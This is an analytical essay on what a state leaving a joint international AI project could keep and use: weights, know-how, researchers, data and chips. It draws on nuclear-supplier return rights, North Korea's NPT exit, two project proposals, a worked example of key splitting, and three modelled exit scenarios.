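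Open-weight models have become more capable, though their lag behind frontier models has stayed much the same. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest frontier models at hacking. By November anyone could download Kimi K3's successor, which matched the restricted Mythos 5 on AISI's new tests.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a trailing model can do. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, which was six or seven months behind the frontier at the time, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

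Hacking ability does lose some of its danger with age, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an old one would exploit. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. This works less well when organisations are slow to install the repairs, as many are.

Other dangers would fade much more slowly. If a model could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen, it would stay dangerous for years, because people can't download an update that protects them from a disease. As with the 1945 bomb design, a better model elsewhere would do little to reduce the threat, so moving ahead of a former partner would not amount to recall. The model might also run on modest hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

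### Models that could produce newer knowledge

Unlike a bomb design, a model capable of AI research could help its holder develop better training methods and then a better model. The holder would no longer be limited to the knowledge they first obtained. Whether this is a serious objection to the argument from ageing depends on how close models are to doing such research without experts.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects them to reach that point soon, although it has revised its dates substantially. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, thought the leading companies' gains from using AI in their own research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

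Epoch AI has also tested how well models do its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and conclude that AI could "not yet" automate the work.

That result does not contradict the AI Futures Project's forecast, which is about later models. Epoch AI's tasks are also an imperfect guide to AI research, because a laboratory can often check automatically whether a change to its training code helped, whereas a person has to judge the quality of a research article. Still, a forecast whose dates have moved a lot is not a firm basis for planning.

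On this evidence, a state that left a joint project today and took the best available model could use it to speed up its own researchers, but probably not to replace them. If the AI Futures Project is right, a state that left a few years from now could take a model able to do nearly all the work of a research staff.

That staff would still need chips for experiments, which use most of AI companies' compute. The remaining partners would have models at least as good and could run more copies of them. Ho expects that faster AI research could widen the gap between developers with a lot of compute and those with little, even if the ratio of their chips stayed the same. A former partner whose model did research would therefore keep improving its AI but might still fall further behind. As its AI improved, it could gain a dangerous ability that it lacked when the partner left.

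## What a state leaving a joint AI project could keep and use

When a state leaves a joint project, the remaining partners can take back only what they have a right to reclaim and are able to reach. Nuclear suppliers have written such rights into their agreements for decades. No state has yet left a joint frontier AI project, so the best guides for AI are two recent proposals for such a project and a worked example.

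### What nuclear suppliers can take back

The United States exports reactors and fuel only to partners that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, found in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires these agreements to include a right of return, except those with recognised nuclear-weapon states. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends an agreement that lets the IAEA inspect its sites, the United States may demand back the nuclear materials and equipment it transferred, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium the partner made with them.

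The clause does not mention knowledge, although other paragraphs of the same section do. One bars the partner from using "sensitive nuclear technology" for a bomb. Another bars it from sharing Restricted Data, a legal category that includes weapons design, without American consent. A third applies all the section's conditions to any plant the partner builds with sensitive technology it has received. Washington might therefore be able to claim a plant a partner built with American know-how, but it has no claim to the know-how itself.

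Much nuclear know-how is also shared outside cooperation agreements. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, explain that sharing nuclear information requires a cooperation agreement only if the information is Restricted Data. The Secretary of Energy can separately authorise the transfer of reactor designs, operating information and training. A right to reclaim what was transferred under an agreement wouldn't cover know-how shared this way.

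It is unclear whether the United States has ever invoked the clause, and Kerr and Nikitin mention no instance. Washington did recover nuclear material from Taiwan, though mostly by applying pressure. In the 1970s American officials came to suspect that Taiwan was working towards a bomb. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, they demanded that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return separated plutonium that the United States had supplied.

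They also wanted the spent fuel from Taiwan's research reactor, which contained more plutonium. Taiwan agreed in June 1982 to send it to America. Nearly four years later, the State Department memo *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* (Negroponte, 1986) reported that about 2,000 rods were still in storage and that the reactor was discharging another 180 a year.

In the late 1980s Taiwan again started building a secret plant to separate plutonium, so losing its earlier facilities had not removed its ability to try. In January 1988 the United States smuggled out Chang Hsien-yi, a Taiwanese scientist who had been informing on the programme. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) reports that Taiwan, under pressure, then gave up the heavy water its reactor needed and some other equipment. The reactor shut down in 1988.

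Washington could not take back what Taiwan's scientists knew, but it monitored them by working with them on permitted research. Few suppliers have that much influence. Canada had supplied the reactor, but the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* attributes American success to Washington's role as Taiwan's protector, which gave it influence it lacked over India and Pakistan.

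American companies had built India's power reactors at Tarapur, and Indian scientists had studied at American nuclear laboratories, before India tested a nuclear device in 1974. American nuclear exports to India stopped after 1980. France then supplied Tarapur's fuel, followed by China and Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Other suppliers can undo a cutoff like this unless they all join it.

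The United States and India signed a new agreement in 2008. It gives the United States a right of return, which it has to invoke within the one-year notice period for ending the agreement. The two sides already understood the exit terms differently before the agreement came into force. Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) compares their views. American officials told Congress that they could give notice and stop cooperation at the same moment, while the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission had said that cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly".

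### North Korea's exit

North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors began to suspect that it was secretly separating plutonium, and suspended the notice that June, just before it took effect. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* recounts that in 1994 the United States was preparing to attack North Korea's reactor and separation plant when former President Jimmy Carter met the country's leader, Kim Il Sung. The talks that followed led to an agreement that year, under which North Korea froze both facilities.

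North Korea completed its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. The treaty requires three months' notice. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the treaty, North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest in 1993.

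North Korea left with the reactor, the separation plant and the people who could run them. It restarted the plants that year and tested a bomb in 2006. Its engineers had evidently kept their skills through about eight years without practice, so a former supplier can't count on a pause of that length to make a partner forget what it learned.

A right to demand equipment back would not have recovered much, because North Korea had built the reactor itself, apparently modelled on a published British design. Its exit still prompted proposals to strengthen such rights. *No Easy Out* (Cirincione, 2005) describes the American position that a state leaving the treaty should lose the benefit of nuclear equipment it had imported as a member. Suppliers would be able to demand that it stop using the equipment and return or destroy it. A working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2015) also suggested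 that suppliers make a departing state return or dismantle "technologies". A state could do this with a centrifuge hall, but hardly with what the hall's operators have learned.

Governments have adopted almost none of this. Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that the one exception is a non-binding Security Council resolution of 2009, which "encouraged" suppliers to get their items back. He attributes the lack of progress partly to governments that want to keep the option of leaving. One of them is Iran. It was still in the treaty in mid-November 2026, when a senior member of its parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

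North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty suggests that partners in a joint AI project should settle the terms of exit while everyone still wants to join. Once a member is thinking of leaving, it has a reason to block those terms, and it may then leave at a day's notice. The comparison is limited, because the treaty is not a joint project and its members had not pooled their secrets with North Korea.

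### Two proposals for a joint project

The most concrete plan for a joint AI project is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cost-effectively than people can. Forethought models the plan on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. It calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

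Five of the project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on them. The project would hire one or more companies to develop its models, and its members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere.

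The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the plan, argues that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, and that the project will be more feasible if Washington runs it from day to day.

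Several safeguards would stop the United States from taking the project over:

- Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states.
- The data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to them.
- The weights would be encrypted, with each founder holding a part. If this proves technically feasible, unlocking them would take the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which is six of the nine.

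These safeguards would also work against a smaller member that left. It would need five other founders to help it unlock the weights, and any four could block this by refusing. The kill switches are a weaker point because, if each founder could use them alone, a departing state could shut down the whole project unless the others removed its access first.

The draft treaty has no exit clause, but it gives the project ownership of the models and everything else the project develops. A state outside the project could buy access to some of its models if it was in "good standing", meaning that it trained no model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission and did not attack members. A state that was not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade, so a leaver would have a reason to keep to the limit. The limit is not tight at first, at ten times the size of the original training run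 in the falling-threshold example, but the project could change it.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a joint project without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with AI researchers, data and chips but not enough of them to reach the frontier alone. They would build a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, so that the best researchers worked together.

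Forethought's plan assumes an American-led project and tries to restrain its leader. Abecassis and colleagues instead want their members to stop depending on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could cut off service, copy sensitive data or hold back the best models. They therefore want members to share research findings and the trade secrets they develop together. They point out that leading laboratories rely on trade secrets much more than on patents. Sharing these secrets would therefore mean sharing the most valuable know-how, which would also be the hardest to recall.

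The founders might license the finished models to members, run them centrally and give members access, or publish them. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration. The choice would largely determine whether a departing state took a model with it.

### Dividing the key to a model

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. Partners who do not trust any single partner with the key can divide it among themselves. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, gives each partner a share and lets any large enough group of them recover the key.

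Suppose that three states want any two of them to be able to unlock a model, and that the key is the number 7. A computer picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the two to draw a straight line:

y = 7 + 3x

The key is the height of the line at x = 0. The first state gets its height at x = 1, which is 10. The second gets 13, the height at x = 2, and the third gets 16, the height at x = 3. The computer then erases the line. Any two states can reconstruct it:

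- First and second: the line rises by 13 − 10 = 3 in one step, so one step back from 10 it is at 10 − 3 = 7.
- First and third: it rises by 16 − 10 = 6 in two steps, or 3 a step, and again 10 − 3 = 7.
- Second and third: it rises by 16 − 13 = 3 in one step, so two steps back from 13 it is at 13 − 6 = 7.

A state on its own can't work out the key, because countless lines pass through a single point. If the first state knows only its 10, the key could be 4 on a line that rises by 6 a step, or 9 on a line that rises by 1. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so one share gives no clue to the key. To require six of nine founders, the computer would draw a curve that takes six points to determine.

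If the third state leaves, the other two can still open the file. They can also make the leaver's share useless by drawing a new line through the same key, such as y = 7 + 5x, and replacing their own shares with 12 and 17. The leaver's old 16 and the first state's new 12 would then give the wrong key, 10. But any two old shares still give 7, so the remaining states have to destroy their old ones. It would be safer to also encrypt the file again with a new key, although this wouldn't protect any copy of the old file the leaver may have saved.

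All of this protects a model in storage, but running the model requires decrypting the weights wherever it runs. Methods of computing on encrypted data exist but have been far too slow for models of this size. Some chips decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that the building's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections when they had physical access to the hardware, as a host state would.

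Weights are harder to protect in training than in storage, because training changes them continually for weeks or months and they have to stay decrypted throughout. A state that hosted a project data centre might therefore have a readable copy of the newest model within its borders on the day it left. Kill switches are meant to prevent this by letting the other members cut the power. Chips lose what is in their working memory when the power goes off, so only the encrypted file would remain, provided the other members acted before the host disconnected the switch.

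### One departure under three designs

How much these arrangements matter becomes clearer if the same state leaves three differently designed projects. The example rests on the following assumptions, which are chosen for simplicity and are not forecasts:

- The leaver is a medium-sized state with no frontier developer of its own. It leaves suddenly, without having prepared.
- The project's best model has a trillion parameters, takes up one terabyte and took 10²⁶ operations to train.
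- The leaver's universities and companies own 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory. Its former partners stop it from buying more.
- The compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, and the leaver manages to learn the newer methods.
- Developers elsewhere keep publishing open-weight models that are three to ten months behind the frontier.

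The designs differ in what the leaver has in its possession on the day it goes. The staff and chip numbers are also assumptions.

| | Hosted access only | Divided weights, mixed staff | Full copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | An encrypted file and one share of the key | A working copy |
| Insights | What any user could notice | What its own researchers learned | Most of what the project wrote down |
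| Staff | People who used the model | 40 researchers from the project's teams | The same 40, and 200 engineers who ran the model at home |
| Data | Its own data and saved answers | The same, and knowledge of how the project chose its data | The full training set |
| Chips | 1,000 | 1,000, and 3,000 project chips on its territory that the others have switched off | 4,000, all working |

Chips largely determine how soon the departing state could train a model as good as the one it had shared. The next table gives the length of the final training run alone, assuming the same speed per chip as in the falling-threshold example. Failed experiments would add more time.

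| Chips | If the run starts at departure | If it starts two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 8 years | About 1 year |
| 4,000 | About 2 years | About 3 months |

### Leaving with hosted access only

If a state had only hosted access, the project closes its accounts when it leaves, and it loses the model within hours, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. It keeps only the insights any attentive user could have gained, and its staff know how to use the model but not how to build one.

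A departing state could be running the best open-weight model within a month. If each copy of a trillion-parameter model runs on eight H200s, 1,000 of these chips could run 125 copies. Ministries and companies would have to retest their software, and some tasks would go worse because the replacement would be several months behind the model they had lost. Engineers could use any saved answers to fine-tune the replacement on the tasks that mattered most.

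Two years later, losing the old model would hardly matter to the state that left, because open-weight models would be better. Its saved answers would have lost most of their value for the same reason. If it had found people able to do the work, it could train a model as good as the old one in about a year, but it would have little reason to. It would be in much the same position as a similar state that had never joined.

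### Leaving with a share of the key

Under the second design, researchers from all the members work together, and no member can unlock the weights alone. A state that leaves is left with a terabyte of encrypted weights if the kill switches work, but it may have a working copy if they fail and the model was running on its territory. The project could guard against this by running its newest models only in the states it trusted most, but that would show the other members that it trusted them less.

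The 40 researchers are the leaver's main gain. In the first month they could write down what they remembered, including which experiments had failed, and start applying the project's post-training methods to an open-weight model. Post-training needs far less compute than training from scratch, so the leaver could do a lot with 1,000 chips. The result would probably still be worse than the project's model, but better than anything the leaver could have made alone. The 40 would know less if the project had been willing to keep its teams strictly separate.

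Some of the leaving state's researchers might not go home if the other partners offered them jobs, visas and far more chips to work with. Hiring them is one of the few ways to deny a former partner their tacit knowledge, but it requires their consent. The leaving state could compete for them in the same way. Abecassis and colleagues think that governments could "call home" many leading researchers with good salaries, enough computing power and an inspiring project.

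After two years, many of the secrets the researchers brought home would be public or out of date, but their skill would still be useful if they had kept practising. They would have trained others, and they could follow new papers and judge which ideas were worth copying. With 1,000 chips, they could train a model as good as the old one in about a year.

The 3,000 chips on the leaver's territory could cut that to three months. The partners could include a right of return in their agreement, as the United States does for reactors, but they would need the leaver's consent to collect the chips. If the chips needed an electronic licence that the project had to renew, they would stay off without being collected. Otherwise, the leaver's engineers would probably have them running again well within two years.

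### Leaving with a full copy

In the third design, every member runs the model in its own data centres. In this example, members also receive the training code and data, as they might in a project that shared its trade secrets. A state that left could take the data as easily as the weights. A training text of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, takes up about 60 terabytes and fits on three large hard drives.

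A state that leaves the project loses nothing on the first day. Its 4,000 chips can run 500 copies of the model, and its engineers already know how to operate them. Within a month, they could fine-tune the model for military use, remove its safeguards or begin distilling it into smaller models.

Two years later, the copy would be worse than models that anyone could download. The code, the data and the 240 experienced people would still be useful, though newer methods would have replaced parts of the code. A year-long run on 4,000 chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If methods had become eight times as efficient since the state left, that run would be equivalent to one of 4 × 10²⁶ operations with the older methods, four times the size of the original run. The state could therefore build a clearly better model than the one it had taken. It would still trail its former partners, whose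 largest run would be 50 times the size of its own if they had increased their compute fivefold a year.

On these assumptions, taking the weights gives the leaver a head start of three to ten months, after which its people and chips matter more. But a joint project might reduce the supply of open-weight models. Forethought's project would have its members stop training frontier models on their own, and it would invite China, whose companies publish most of the best open-weight models. If the project succeeded, open-weight models might fall far behind, and a stolen or retained copy of the project's weights could remain the best model outside it for years.

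A departing member also could not fully recall what it had contributed. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members pool their own datasets, which might include medical or industrial records. A member that left could ask for its files back, but its former partners would keep every model already trained on them.

### What tighter designs cost

Members learn less from a project that is easy to recall. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership they propose would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because it would attract talented people, produce good datasets and build up national AI industries able to work with the most advanced systems. A state that left would keep nearly all of these benefits. If the partners removed them to make departure less dangerous, members would lose much of what they joined to gain.

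It would be particularly hard to persuade bridge powers to accept hosted access. Abecassis and colleagues compare the ways a country can get frontier AI, and rate buying access to closed models as cheap at first but vulnerable to a cut-off. Most members of a project that offered only hosted access would be in much the same position, although they would at least have a vote on how the host behaved. Forethought would also give members a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips, which might be enough for a small state that could not hope to build its own models. This offer would be less attractive to a country with strong researchers who wanted to work on the models themselves.

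Secrecy within the project would hurt the leading state too. Forethought lists access to other countries' talent among the reasons for the United States to join, and those people could contribute little if they weren't allowed to see how the models work. Mixed teams under a divided key are a reasonable compromise, because they let members contribute and learn without giving any of them a finished model. But the teams would be slow if officials from six countries had to approve every decryption, so the project would probably have to leave its working models unlocked most of the time.

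The host might also be the one to leave. If it held the only copy of the model, the other members would lose access at once and have no way to get it back. Under Forethought's plan, if the United States left, it would take half the chips and probably the company that had built the models, along with most of its staff. The eight remaining founders could still unlock the encrypted weights and run them on the other half of the chips, while the United States would need help from five of them to unlock its copy. It might not need that copy, since it could train a replacement with the staff and chips it took. The others could slow this down by withholding the Dutch lithography machines needed to make new chips, but they would still be relying on the old model while the people who built it developed the next one.
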